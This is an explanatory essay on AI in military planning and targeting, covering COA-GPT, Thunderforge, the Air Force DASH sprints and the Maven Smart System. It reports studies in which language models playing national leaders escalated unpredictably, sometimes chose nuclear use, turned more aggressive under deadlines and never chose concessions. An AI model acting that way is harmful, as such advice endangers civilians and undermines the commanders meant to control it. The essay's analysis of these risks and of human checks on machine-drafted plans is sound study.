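Even without corrections, the text-only version scored higher on average than the earlier AI systems in the comparison, one of which had needed 112,000 practice battles. Corrections raised the average score and made the scores more consistent. The best version scored 3.4% below a human expert, who could steer units by mouse and keyboard throughout the battle. But COA-GPT lost more friendly units than the other methods did. The researchers suspect this is because each unit kept its opening order to the end, while the other methods could adjust from moment to moment.

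So a general-purpose model given a few lines of doctrine could write a workable plan when it had every enemy position and the enemy never adapted. Part of the final score also reflects human expertise, because someone who understood the battle wrote the corrections.

### What the score leaves out

In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, compares COA-GPT's scoring to the body counts that Robert McNamara's Pentagon used to measure progress in Vietnam. He objects that counting destroyed units favours attrition over manoeuvring around the enemy to avoid much of the fighting. The score also omits collateral damage, morale and the enemy's will to fight. A plan that scores well in the simulator may still fail in a real battle.

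This would have mattered to the admiral, who wanted to keep the fighting out of the fishing towns. COA-GPT's score doesn't account for towns, so hunting the launchers would probably have scored higher because it destroys more of the enemy. Designers could add a penalty for civilian harm, but someone would then have to decide how many points to deduct for harm to a family. The Joint Chiefs already refuse to decide on high-casualty strikes by numbers alone, and the same reasoning applies to the plan that produces those strikes.

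Gallitelli nevertheless wants armies to use such tools. A human staff usually has time for two or three courses of action, which take hours or days to develop, while a model could produce dozens. It could also let a headquarters keep planning after attacks have forced its staff to scatter. He proposes that a successor should give confidence estimates and ranges of risk instead of a single score, and revise its orders as the battle changes.

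### Thunderforge and later designs

In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for adopting commercial technology, chose Scale AI to lead a project called Thunderforge. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) describes it as a prototype to speed up large-scale military planning. Thunderforge is meant for the US headquarters responsible for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, a much larger scale of planning than COA-GPT's task of moving 16 units across a river. The headquarters were to use it first for developing campaigns, allocating resources across a theatre, and strategic assessment.

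Scale AI's partners are Microsoft and Anduril, whose software combines data from drones and other sensors, and the contract's value was not public, according to Defense One (2025). The contract announcement, quoted by MeriTalk, describes AI agents that simulate war games and refine proposed courses of action. The same system would therefore help write and test plans. The unit's director, Doug Beck, said it would help US forces plan and adapt "at machine speed" (ExecutiveGov, 2025). DefenseScoop (2025) reported a plan to extend the software to more of the US military if it met expectations.

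Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that Indo-Pacific Command was about to use its Thunderforge work in Pacific Sentry, a yearly exercise in which headquarters staff fight a simulated enemy. Bob Stephenson, the command's director of requirements and resources, said it was the first time they had used the online AI tools. An exercise is a good place to find out whether planners notice a machine's mistakes, but neither an article written beforehand nor a contract announcement can show whether they did.

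Researchers have meanwhile moved from a single model towards several with separate jobs. In *IFPV* (2026), a hierarchy of agents turns the commander's intent into a sequence of actions, and a second component simulates an adversary to look for weaknesses in the plan. The paper reports 19.4% better mission success and 41.7% lower operational cost than a language model that plans in one step. These results support dividing up the work, but they come from a comparison with a simpler machine rather than a human staff. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes another design for automating this part of planning. The Air Force has tried option generators with human operators, but for decisions during a battle rather than for campaign plans.

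### Language models in crisis games

Much of the evidence on how language models handle military choices comes from simulated crises in which they play national leaders or their advisers, rather than from campaign planning. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set eight simulated nations against one another for 14 turns, each representing a day. They tested five models, with a single model playing all eight nations in each game. Each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to nuclear attack. All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict, sometimes from a peaceful start, and in rare cases models used nuclear weapons.

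That experiment had no human players, so it couldn't show whether people would have done better. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts in 48 teams to play a US–China crisis near the Taiwan Strait, and had three OpenAI models simulate teams in the same game. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, but the newer GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for only 10 and 9. The models were more restrained than the experts in some ways and more aggressive in others. For example, all three were more likely to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let a new AI weapon do the targeting.

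Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, replied that users can fix much of this themselves. They repeated a simplified version of the 14-day game with one small model, running it ten times for each change they tried. Lowering the randomness of the model's output cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Instructing the model to think through de-escalation before acting cut it by 57%. They concluded that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature.

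Their result shows that fifty words can make a model much more cautious, so a different fifty could presumably make it more aggressive. However, they acknowledge that they did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their aims, so a country that gave everything away could still have scored well.

The models of 2026 are more capable, but time pressure still changes what they do. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with a total of 329 turns. He scored their moves on a scale that reached 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but didn't show them the scores. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175, a level Payne calls nuclear posturing. In games with a deadline, the median peak was 900, above the level for threatening a strategic nuclear attack, and the model's win rate rose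 from zero to 75%. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

Payne's deadlines were turns by which the crisis had to end, not limits on how long a model could think. He also wrote them into particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios could explain part of the jump. Even so, the result suggests that planning software tested in an unhurried exercise may behave differently in a crisis.

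*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies. The team, from CSIS and Scale AI, the company that leads Thunderforge, wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the wording. They put each resulting question to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of answers, but each chose use in less than 2%. The average rate for threats and use together was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Some of that gap may be justified, because countries have different doctrines.

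On the crisis questions, all five runs gave the same answer only 43% of the time, and on 24% of the questions the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. An officer who asks only once cannot know whether a second request would bring different advice. Consistency does not guarantee caution either, since Gemini was the most consistent model on these questions and also chose nuclear use most often.

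### How far the games resemble staff work

A planner could fairly object that these games don't resemble her job. In most of them, the models act as heads of state deciding whether to fight, while the admiral's staff already has an order to reopen the channel. Proposing to bomb a radar isn't a failure of restraint when the president has ordered force. These models also pick from a list, whereas a staff writes plans and argues about them.

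The list of options can distort the answer. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of questions, the models chose it in 19% of answers to crisis questions and 39% of answers to the rest. These answers mostly proposed combining options or attaching conditions, as a good staff officer would. The team also had no answers from human experts to the same questions, so it can't say whether five experts would agree with each other more often than five runs of a model. A system that gives a model its own instructions, documents and tools may also behave differently from the model alone.

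These objections seriously weaken the claim that language models give warlike advice. They weaken the findings about repetition, wording and deadlines less, because staff who use an agent will also word a question in one particular way, often ask it only once, and often be in a hurry. It is still unclear whether the effects are as large in real planning, but a headquarters could easily find out by giving its system the same planning problem twenty times.

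### Four controls on a machine-drafted plan

Staffs already have most of the tools they need to guard against a bad draft, because human planners produce bad drafts too. Four of these tools are especially useful when AI writes the options.

The first is for the commander to write down her intent and her criteria before she sees any of the machine's options. In the admiral's case, the criteria might be to reopen the channel within ten days, keep the fighting out of the towns, and lose no more than one escort. Writing these first gives her an independent standard for judging the options. If she reads the options first, she may choose criteria that favour the one she already likes.

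Giving the model the intent is useful but doesn't ensure that the model will follow it. Lamparth and colleagues tested this by adding and removing the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect US service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation. With the priorities in the briefing, GPT-3.5 became more likely to fire on Chinese vessels and to run the AI weapon fully automatically. GPT-4 and GPT-4o became less likely to choose to hold fire unless fired upon. A model or a person could have made these choices by putting the protection of service members above avoiding escalation. The models are old, but officers should still check each option against the intent themselves.

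The second control is the traditional war game against a human opponent. A simulator can run a plan hundreds of times, but only against the behaviour that its designers gave the enemy. The officer playing Tarsk can try something they did not anticipate, such as hiding a launcher in a car ferry.

A third control is to have a separate team or model challenge the favoured course of action. Gallitelli proposes specialised red teams of experts in machine learning, field operations and electronic warfare, who would attack the software before and after it enters service, for example by corrupting its data. The admiral also needs people to attack the plan. A second model could do part of that cheaply, but Lamparth and colleagues found that when a model simulated a team's discussion, the players kept up a "farcical harmony". Even labelling the players as "pacifist" or "aggressive sociopath" made no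 significant difference to the results. A separate critic with its own instructions, as in *IFPV*, may do better. But if it runs on the same underlying model and is given the same intelligence summary, it is likely to miss some of the same things as the first model.

The fourth control is a list of the plan's assumptions, each signed by a named officer. Gallitelli wants software to let commanders trace the logic and assumptions behind a recommendation. Planning staffs already write assumptions down, and a model can list them in seconds. With the signature, a specific person must find out whether each assumption is true. Staff might accept "The launchers cannot aim without the coastal radars" on a slide without checking it, but an intelligence officer who had to sign it would be more likely to call someone who knows the missile.

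### What happens when time is short

Each of these controls takes time, which can look wasted when a machine writes a plan in seconds. Anchoring, the pull of the first figure or option people see, makes it tempting to settle for that plan. In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated the percentage of UN members that were African. The median guess was 25% among those who saw the wheel stop at 10, and 45% among those who saw 65. If a random number can shift estimates that much, a polished plan with arrows and casualty figures could well have some influence on a tired staff, though guessing about trivia is very different from planning a campaign. Anchoring works alongside automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it enough.

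Writing the intent first takes less effort than any other safeguard, perhaps an hour, and it should be the last one a staff drops. A hurried staff may ask the agent to draft the intent as well, which removes the safeguard even though the paperwork is still in order.

Asking for more options helps little if they all rest on the same false assumption. Suppose that, according to the intelligence summary in the prompt, the launchers depend on the coastal radars, and the agent offers twelve ways to reopen the channel. Some bomb the radars, some jam them and some land marines beside them. These plans differ significantly, as COA-GPT's instructions required. But if fishing boats are radioing the convoy's position to the launch crews, all twelve fail because the crews can target the convoy without the radars.

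More options also make it harder to find time for war-gaming. If a team needs three hours to war-game one option properly, three options take nine hours and thirty take ninety. A staff with thirty options and one day must either discard most of them unexamined or rely on the machine's simulation. It is probably better to keep the number small, even when the software could supply more.

Supporters of these tools respond, with good reason, that drafting is the part worth speeding up. Suppose the admiral has 24 hours to produce a plan, and drafting options normally takes ten of them. If an agent cuts that to one hour, her staff gains nine hours, just enough to war-game three options by hand. On this view, the main threat to judgement is the old process, which leaves officers exhausted and with no time to question the options they have drafted.

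That would be an improvement, provided the staff keeps the nine hours. Some of that time should go to subordinate units, which need it to prepare. But a superior who knows that plans now take an hour may want this one sooner. Gallitelli also lists smaller staffs among the benefits of automated planning, and an army that removes officers loses the hours they could have spent thinking. Officers who stop drafting also lose what they learn from it. The major who spent a day trying to make the marine landing work knows why it doesn't. A commander who wants to benefit from faster drafting would have to protect the saved time in her schedule, for example by refusing to approve a plan until someone has war-gamed it and signed its assumptions.

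If nobody catches the error, it moves down the chain with the targets. The relay tower beside the hospital is on the list because destroying it is supposed to help blind the launchers. Analysts can identify the tower correctly, planners can choose the smallest suitable weapon, and the casualty estimate can be accurate. When the case reaches the Secretary of War, the lawyers weigh the expected deaths against the advantage of blinding the launchers. If the crews are getting their information from fishing boats, that advantage is close to zero, but the lawyers would find no sign of this in the target folder. The mistake may not become clear until the assessment phase, when missiles are still hitting ships after the tower is down.

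## Choosing among machine-generated options during a battle

Once fighting starts, air battle managers take over much of the choosing from the admiral's planners. They are the officers and airmen who watch the radar picture and direct aircraft by radio and chat. When the launcher appears beside the fish-packing shed, a captain has to find a weapon that will destroy it, an aircraft that carries the weapon and has enough fuel, a route around Tarsk's air defences, a sensor to keep the vehicle in view, and a data link to connect them. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, Capt. Steven Mohan, a battle manager, calls this search "a very slow process".

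Other tasks wait while an operator chooses among the machine's options, and each choice limits the next. If the operator sends the only aircraft with the right bomb to attack a shed, they can't use it against a patrol boat that appears ten minutes later.

A US Air Force model splits command and control into 52 decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. Three of the 13 form a sequence. Someone decides whether an object calls for action and what kind, then matches "effectors" to it (anything that can produce the wanted effect, from a bomb to a jammer), then adds the refuelling, escorts and timing needed to carry out the action. The Air Force calls the resulting plan a battle course of action, and it covers one job in a battle rather than a campaign.

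### The DASH experiments

Since April 2025 the Air Force has tried AI on these decisions in two-week events in Las Vegas called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and a team of military coders write the software during the events, with battle managers beside them. The battle managers first work through a scenario with their usual tools, to give a human-only baseline, and later do similar ones with the new software.

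The first sprint brought together US and Canadian battle managers, four companies and one military team. The software had to recommend actions, such as strikes, rescues or resupply, that were within the rules of engagement. An official press release, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that average decision time fell seven-fold and that the software produced three times as many valid solutions. Col. Christopher Cannon, who led the effort, said machine errors were "on par with human error". The tools included AI agents, according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*.

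Six companies and a military team took part in DASH 2, a July 2025 experiment in matching weapons to targets. According to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*, the software made recommendations in under ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than human-only teams. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour. Accuracy was again on par with people's, and the department said that one change to an algorithm would have raised one tool's share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

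Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, who works on the programme, was more guarded. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), he says the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human staff produced three in about 16 minutes, but that not all of the machine's options were viable. The mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gives the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor proposed for a cloudy day. The coders may not have been entirely to blame, since Lt. Col. Shawn Finney, whose squadron hosts the sprints, admits in DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* that some wrong answers arose because the Air Force hadn't supplied any weather variables.

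The speed figures don't agree either. Claude's times imply a 120-fold gain, but Col. John Ohlund, the programme's director, told DefenseScoop that the gain was 16-fold. The two were probably measuring different things.

### The coalition trial and the 2026 events

British operators joined the Americans and Canadians for DASH 3 in September 2025, where the task was to produce complete courses of action for a battle. The problems included moving aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a disabled navy ship as it drifted. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

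That is a large gap, but it compares the best of seven tools with typical human performance, and Henley gives no score for the other six. Ohlund listed more caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately took the crews outside their normal training, gave them unfamiliar data and put them under pressure. One participant had two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which the crews often forgot or misremembered. The company with the best tool had also cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use, so some of the 97% reflects human preparation. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and organisers had to feed in the weather by hand, for example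 by announcing that an airfield had closed.

Even so, a real battle would also give tired people unfamiliar problems, and software that stores the range of every missile would help them. A battle manager whose own plans fail half the time should be willing to look at the software's plans.

In May 2026 the Air Force joined the three decisions into one sequence, using software from different companies. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) quotes a battle manager, Capt. Adam Sochia, whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one job and could do five or six in that time with the software. Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that the data was still being analyzed.

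Joining the tools saves time, but each one depends on the output of the one before it. If the first tool doesn't list jamming as a possible action, the second will never propose a jammer. If each of three tools were right nine times in ten, with independent errors, the sequence would be right only about 73% of the time.

The Air Force ran another sprint in July 2026. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a harder test, in which the rules of engagement changed during the scenario and the trade-offs had no perfect answer. A scientist from the Air Force's research laboratory said the event showed that a well-designed human-machine team can free up an operator's mental capacity. The release contains no accuracy scores.

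The scores from all these events come from the Air Force, which designed the scenarios, analysed the results and hopes to buy this kind of software. In a short summary, the Royal Australian Air Force endorses the coalition trial's findings but adds no data. Henley doesn't explain what made an option "viable and tactically valid" or who judged it, which an outside evaluator would need to know first.

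### Three hundred options for one problem

Six thousand solutions to 20 problems is 300 for each problem. Spread over an hour, it is one every 0.6 seconds.

If a crew takes the 20 problems one at a time, with three minutes for each, a battle manager who spends 30 seconds on an option can look at six of the 300, or 2%. Giving every option ten seconds would take him 50 minutes for a single problem and almost 17 hours for all 20. He will therefore choose from the options at the top of the list.

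Software can reasonably generate options that nobody reads, just as chess programs examine millions of positions to suggest one move. Many of the 300 options are probably minor variations, since five aircraft, four weapons, five routes and three launch times already make 300 combinations. But the extra options help the battle manager only if the software puts the right ones at the top.

### What the ranking decides

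A ranking function scores each option and sorts the list by score. The simplest kind adds points for things the commander wants, such as a high chance of destroying the target, and subtracts points for things she doesn't want, such as using scarce missiles or killing civilians. The number of points for each is its weight.

The table applies this to the launcher, using invented figures. The software adds one point for each percentage point of success and deducts ten for each scarce missile used. The last two columns differ only in how many points it deducts for each expected civilian death.

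| Option | Chance of success | Expected civilian deaths | Scarce missiles used | Score at 5 points per death | Score at 30 points per death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter with a large bomb | 95% | 2 | 0 | 85 | 35 |
| Cruise missile from a frigate | 90% | 1 | 1 | 75 | 50 |
| Drone with a small missile | 75% | 0.5 | 0 | 72.5 | 60 |

Raising the weight on a civilian death above about 13 points puts the drone ahead of the bomb. A weight of five treats one more expected civilian death as acceptable if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points.

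With three options, the captain can see the drone at the bottom of the list and choose it anyway. With 300, the first ten might all use the fighter with the large bomb and differ only in route and timing. He could approve one of them in good faith without learning that a drone was available. Whoever chose the ranking weight would have made the most important decision about the people in the fishing town, perhaps weeks earlier and in another country.

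Ohlund told DefenseScoop that the software in DASH 2 could rank its recommendations by the commander's intent and the changing situation. Commanders normally state their intent in a paragraph of prose, without numerical values for goals such as keeping a channel open or keeping the fighting out of towns. Someone has to supply those values, and the official accounts of the sprints don't identify that person. The developers had two weeks to write the code and sat beside battle managers, so it could easily be a programmer who sets the values after asking a nearby captain what seems reasonable. Neither the programmer nor the captain has the authority to decide how much risk to civilians the force will accept.

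A tool built on a language model may have no explicit weights for the factors it compares. The model processes a description of the situation and ranks the options, perhaps with a sentence of explanation. The ranking still reflects a trade-off, but a reviewer can find it only by changing the facts of a case, such as the number of people in the shed, and seeing when the ranking changes.

The admiral should therefore set or approve the weights before the battle. If she doesn't think about people in points, her staff could show her pairs of worked cases, ask which option she would take in each, and calculate weights that fit her answers. They would have to repeat this as conditions changed, because a weight on missiles chosen when the magazines were full will be wrong when they are half empty. In serious cases, doctrine would still require her own judgement.

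Officials sometimes understate how much this arrangement changes the person's job. In SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, Ohlund uses "on the loop" for a setup in which the computer makes all the recommendations, "triaging, prioritizing and sequencing", and a person makes some final decisions. That person is still in the loop by the usual definition, but Ohlund is right to mark a difference, because picking from a sorted list is not the same job as helping to draw it up.

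### What "on par" leaves out

An error rate equal to a human's is an achievement for software written in two weeks. But the captain also needs to know what kinds of mistakes the software makes, because the rate only measures how often it makes them.

An error rate doesn't measure how serious the mistakes are. If a human crew and a program each get ten answers in a hundred wrong, the crew's ten mistakes might all waste fuel, while nine of the program's waste fuel and one leads to a clinic being bombed. A commander would not regard the two as equally safe.

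Several options can also share the same mistake. If the program has no weather data, cloud can ruin every option that uses an infrared weapon, and comparing those options with one another won't reveal the problem. Ten options would all be wrong only once in ten billion problems if each had a one-in-ten chance of being wrong, but that calculation assumes their errors are independent. The missing data would also affect every crew using the program. Human crews have blind spots too, but different crews are less likely to have the same one.

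Even when the rates are equal, software that produces more options also produces more bad ones. If a tool offered 300 options for each problem and 70% were valid, 90 would be bad. These may do no harm if they are all at the bottom of the list, but the captain can't tell whether they are from an average over the whole list.

The DASH scores alone can't show how well the software would handle unfamiliar situations, because its developers practised for two weeks on scenarios resembling the final ones. An older Air Force target-recognition system did badly when conditions changed. Its developers had trained it to find a single surface-to-air missile from an oblique angle, and testers then used it to find several from almost directly overhead. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* reports that it was right only 25% of the time but assigned its choices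 90% confidence. That system was an image classifier, and a program that matches weapons to targets may perform better when conditions change.

The most useful figure would be the error rate of the decisions people make after seeing the machine's options. A tool that is wrong 30% of the time could be good if battle managers catch nearly all the bad options, while one that is wrong 3% of the time could be dangerous if they approve whatever comes first. The Air Force may have this figure, since the Department of War reports that DASH 2 compared human-only teams with human-machine teams on quality as well as speed. But the accuracy results the Air Force released are for the software rather than the final decisions.

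### Giving the battle manager a real choice

A list of four or five options would be short enough to read, but the options need to be really different. One way to get different options is to show the one that does best on each count, such as the most likely to work, the quickest, the one that uses the fewest scarce missiles and the one least dangerous to civilians. The drone would then appear on the captain's screen however much weight a programmer had given to civilian deaths. Some options would be poor choices overall, but the captain could dismiss each in 30 seconds.

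Reasons also help if they show the gaps in an option as well as its merits. In DASH 2 the software often displayed reasons for its rankings, and DefenseScoop reports that these gave battle managers more confidence, which is an improvement only when the option is good. "Aircraft nearby, high hit rate" may be true of the infrared missile but leaves out the cloud. A line reading "cloud cover: no data" would have been more useful, because the captain could have checked the sky.

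The person choosing may also lack the knowledge to judge the reasons for an option. Staff Sgt. Jacob Mucheberger, who took part in DASH 2, said he would instinctively send a reconnaissance aircraft where a satellite might do the job with less risk. He saw the value of software that suggests things he wouldn't have thought of, but said he didn't have the training to make full use of other services' systems. So the most valuable suggestions may be the ones he is least able to check. Someone who knows the satellite could check them for him, but that would take a few more minutes.

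Hard constraints are stronger than weights because no advantage can outweigh them. The admiral could rule out any bomb whose blast would reach the school, or require each frigate to keep four missiles for its own defence. The software then removes every option that breaks a rule, and lawyers can study the rules days ahead. But a rule against using infrared weapons in cloud does nothing if the program has no weather report. Rules can also go out of date within hours. A count of how many options each rule removed would help the captain notice when a rule had become too strict or had stopped working.

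Finally, the captain must be able to reject the whole list. He is formally free to do so, since a person makes the final decision, but in practice it depends on how long the crew needs to produce an alternative. A crew working at the pace Sochia described has ten or twelve minutes for each job. If it rejects the machine's options and builds a plan by hand, that job takes most of the hour and four or five others wait. The captain would need a very good reason to accept that delay with a convoy on its way.

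The captain needs an easier way to reject the machine's options. Sometimes he can repair an option instead of discarding it. First Lt. Ashley Nguyen, who took part in the coalition trial, told Henley that some of the machine's outputs were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation to build on. For options he can't repair, the admiral could agree on a default beforehand. In the launcher's case, the convoy could stop outside missile range while the drone keeps watching the shed, which would give the captain time to look for a better option.

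## How targets are found and nominated in the Maven Smart System

All of the captain's options depended on the vehicle beside the fish-packing shed being a missile launcher. If it was a refrigerated lorry, they were all equally wrong. In a US headquarters today, the label "launcher" could easily have come from the Maven Smart System, which staff use to find and nominate possible targets.

People often use "Maven" for two different things. The first was a set of models that detect objects in images. Palantir's platform came later, and lets staff see those detections beside other intelligence and act on them.

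### From drone video to a command platform

The Pentagon started Project Maven in April 2017 because it was recording far more drone video than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast (Bateman and Manson, 2026), describes a case in which five people stared at a screen all day and still missed a lot. Much of what the public knows about the project comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about it.

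Maven's early technology was crude. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, describes a $120,000 demonstration in which a model put a white dot on the screen whenever one kind of object appeared. By December 2017, according to the encyclopedia article *Project Maven*, people had labelled 150,000 images by hand to train better models. The special operators who first received the software, in Somalia, found it useless and disconnected it. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Still, more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong.

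Google supplied some of the models but decided not to renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. The project's chief, Marine Col. Drew Cukor, turned to Palantir for what Manson calls a Google Earth for war, a map on which an officer could click a dot, take its coordinates and begin targeting.

The Army's 18th Airborne Corps turned that map into a targeting tool through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. In one exercise, around 2020, soldiers destroyed a tank that an AI program had located, a first for the Army, according to OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the corps used Maven to find Russian forces and passed the results to the Ukrainians. It called these results "points of interest" to avoid implying that the United States was fighting. Kraus reports that it sent 70 on some days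 and 267 on the busiest.

Maven gained language models later. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Anthropic's Claude has so far powered Maven's language functions, under a partnership that Palantir announced in November 2024. Staff can ask questions in ordinary English and use the model to look for patterns across thousands of detections. Manson explains that language models speed up the steps after detection; they do not identify the vehicles in the images.

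Claude's place in Maven is now in doubt. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, President Trump ordered federal agencies to move away from Claude within six months. Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to provide models on classified networks, but CSIS found it unclear which of them, if any, would run in Maven. Replacing Claude would not affect the detection models, but it could change how the system answers questions and summarises reports. Staff who had learned where Claude tends to go wrong would have to learn the weaknesses of another model.

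In March 2026, Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a program of record, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The Pentagon's renamed Super Intelligence Office now supports it, according to Soldier Systems (2026).

### One vehicle, from image to strike package

The published descriptions are detailed enough to trace how the system would handle the vehicle by the shed, though what each person would do is partly guesswork.

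Maven can only process what somebody has pointed a sensor at. The platform takes in drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In the Tarsk operation, a collection manager has put a drone over the harbour because a convoy is due. She could send it elsewhere, or ask for a radar satellite if cloud is forecast. An empty area on the map looks the same whether nothing is there or nobody has looked, so her choice is easy to forget later.

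The detection model then examines the video. Developers trained this neural network on images in which people had outlined and named the objects. For each frame, it produces boxes, each with a label and a score. Maven shows a possible target inside a yellow box and, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*, attaches a location to each detection. A detection system normally has a threshold, a score below which no box appears. Lowering the threshold lets the system detect more launchers, but it also mislabels more lorries as launchers.

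An analyst reviews the label and can reject it, change it to "lorry" or ask for a view from another angle. CSIS describes this validation as quick and straightforward, which is true for objects the system has boxed. If the threshold is 0.5 and a second launcher, under a fishing net, scores 0.3, no box appears for the analyst to validate. He would find that launcher only by watching the video himself, and the Pentagon built Maven to relieve analysts of that work.

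The next step is fusion. A receiver picked up a military radio near the harbour four minutes earlier, and an informant mentioned missile crews in the town yesterday. The platform puts all three reports on one map, and the analyst decides whether they concern the same vehicle. The radio might belong to a police post 300 metres away, so he can separate the reports or call the unit that intercepted the signal.

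The platform helps most with gathering data. In an interview that CSIS quotes, Cukor said that staff used to spend 97% of their time getting the data together and 3% analysing it. Those figures are probably impressions rather than measurements, but copying coordinates from one screen to another does take time, and a mistyped digit can move a strike to the wrong street. However, an officer with several screens could see when two of them disagreed, and a single map may hide the disagreement unless its designers have taken care to show it.

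If the analyst still thinks the vehicle is a launcher, he opens a target record and nominates it. The record needs a location, a time, images and the reason for the identification, but it can contain very little detail. The points of interest sent to Ukraine often consisted of an elevation, a time stamp and a slightly imprecise location. A language model can help draft the description, but the analyst has to add what he is unsure about, such as "launch tube not visible" or "same cab as local fish lorries". If he writes only "launcher", everyone who uses the record after him will think he was certain.

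The software then proposes and ranks aircraft, ships or guns that could make the strike. According to CSIS, users in the Pentagon's public demonstrations compare them on factors such as time to strike, distance and fuel. The captain can pick a different one. But the people choosing the weapon don't check the identification, so several more people can handle the case without adding any evidence that the vehicle is a launcher.

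Finally, the approving officer sees a package. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes one that includes the direction of attack, the munitions and other data for the strike unit. A commander can select the package by clicking on a screen. The approving officer can refuse it, delay it or ask for a smaller weapon. She can also go back to the images if the screen makes that easy and she has a reason to look, such as the analyst's note about the missing launch tube.

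### What the numbers count

Maven's reputation rests on a few figures, and "target" means something different in several of them. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026), testimony to Congress by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, counts targets that US forces struck. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps, counts decisions, including decisions to leave something alone.

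| Figure | What it counts | Earliest source found | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 179 data feeds | Sources connected to US Central Command's version in 2024 | Manson's reporting, cited by CSIS | Gives no idea of how good or how recent the data is |
| 1,000 targets a day, rising to 5,000 | Targets the system can "process", before and after language models | Manson, cited by GZERO Media | "Process" has no public definition |
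| 1,000 an hour | Decisions to choose or dismiss a target | Probasco | An Army ambition, not a result |
| 20 people instead of 2,000 | Staff in a targeting cell | Probasco | Comes from exercises, with no stated measure of performance |
| 70 to 267 a day | Points of interest sent to Ukraine | Manson's book, cited by Kraus | Doesn't show how many were correct |
| Over 13,000 | Targets struck in the Iran war | Stanley | Doesn't show what Maven contributed to each |

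The claim of a fivefold rise, from 1,000 to 5,000 targets, appears to come from one person. CSIS traces the claim that language models make targeting five times faster to an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which produces Maven's computer-vision models. The official was presumably in a position to know, but also had an interest in the programme looking good. A system can also process 5,000 targets, in that it sorts and files them, without anyone closely examining more than a few hundred.

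Later accounts of Maven present the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour as an existing capability. Probasco describes it as something Army leaders hoped for. Sandboxx later wrote that the system could nominate up to 1,000 targets, and a news digest on SoylentNews says it generates 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour. But decisions include rejecting possible targets, so a unit that dismissed 990 lorries and picked out ten launchers in an hour would have met the Army's goal while nominating only ten targets.

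Even as a goal, 1,000 decisions an hour leaves little time for each one. A cell of 20 people making all of them would have 72 seconds of one person's attention per decision. Most of the lorries would need much less than that. But if one person spent 20 minutes on each of the ten launchers, a reasonable amount for a strike in a town, the launchers would take a sixth of the cell's total working time for that hour.

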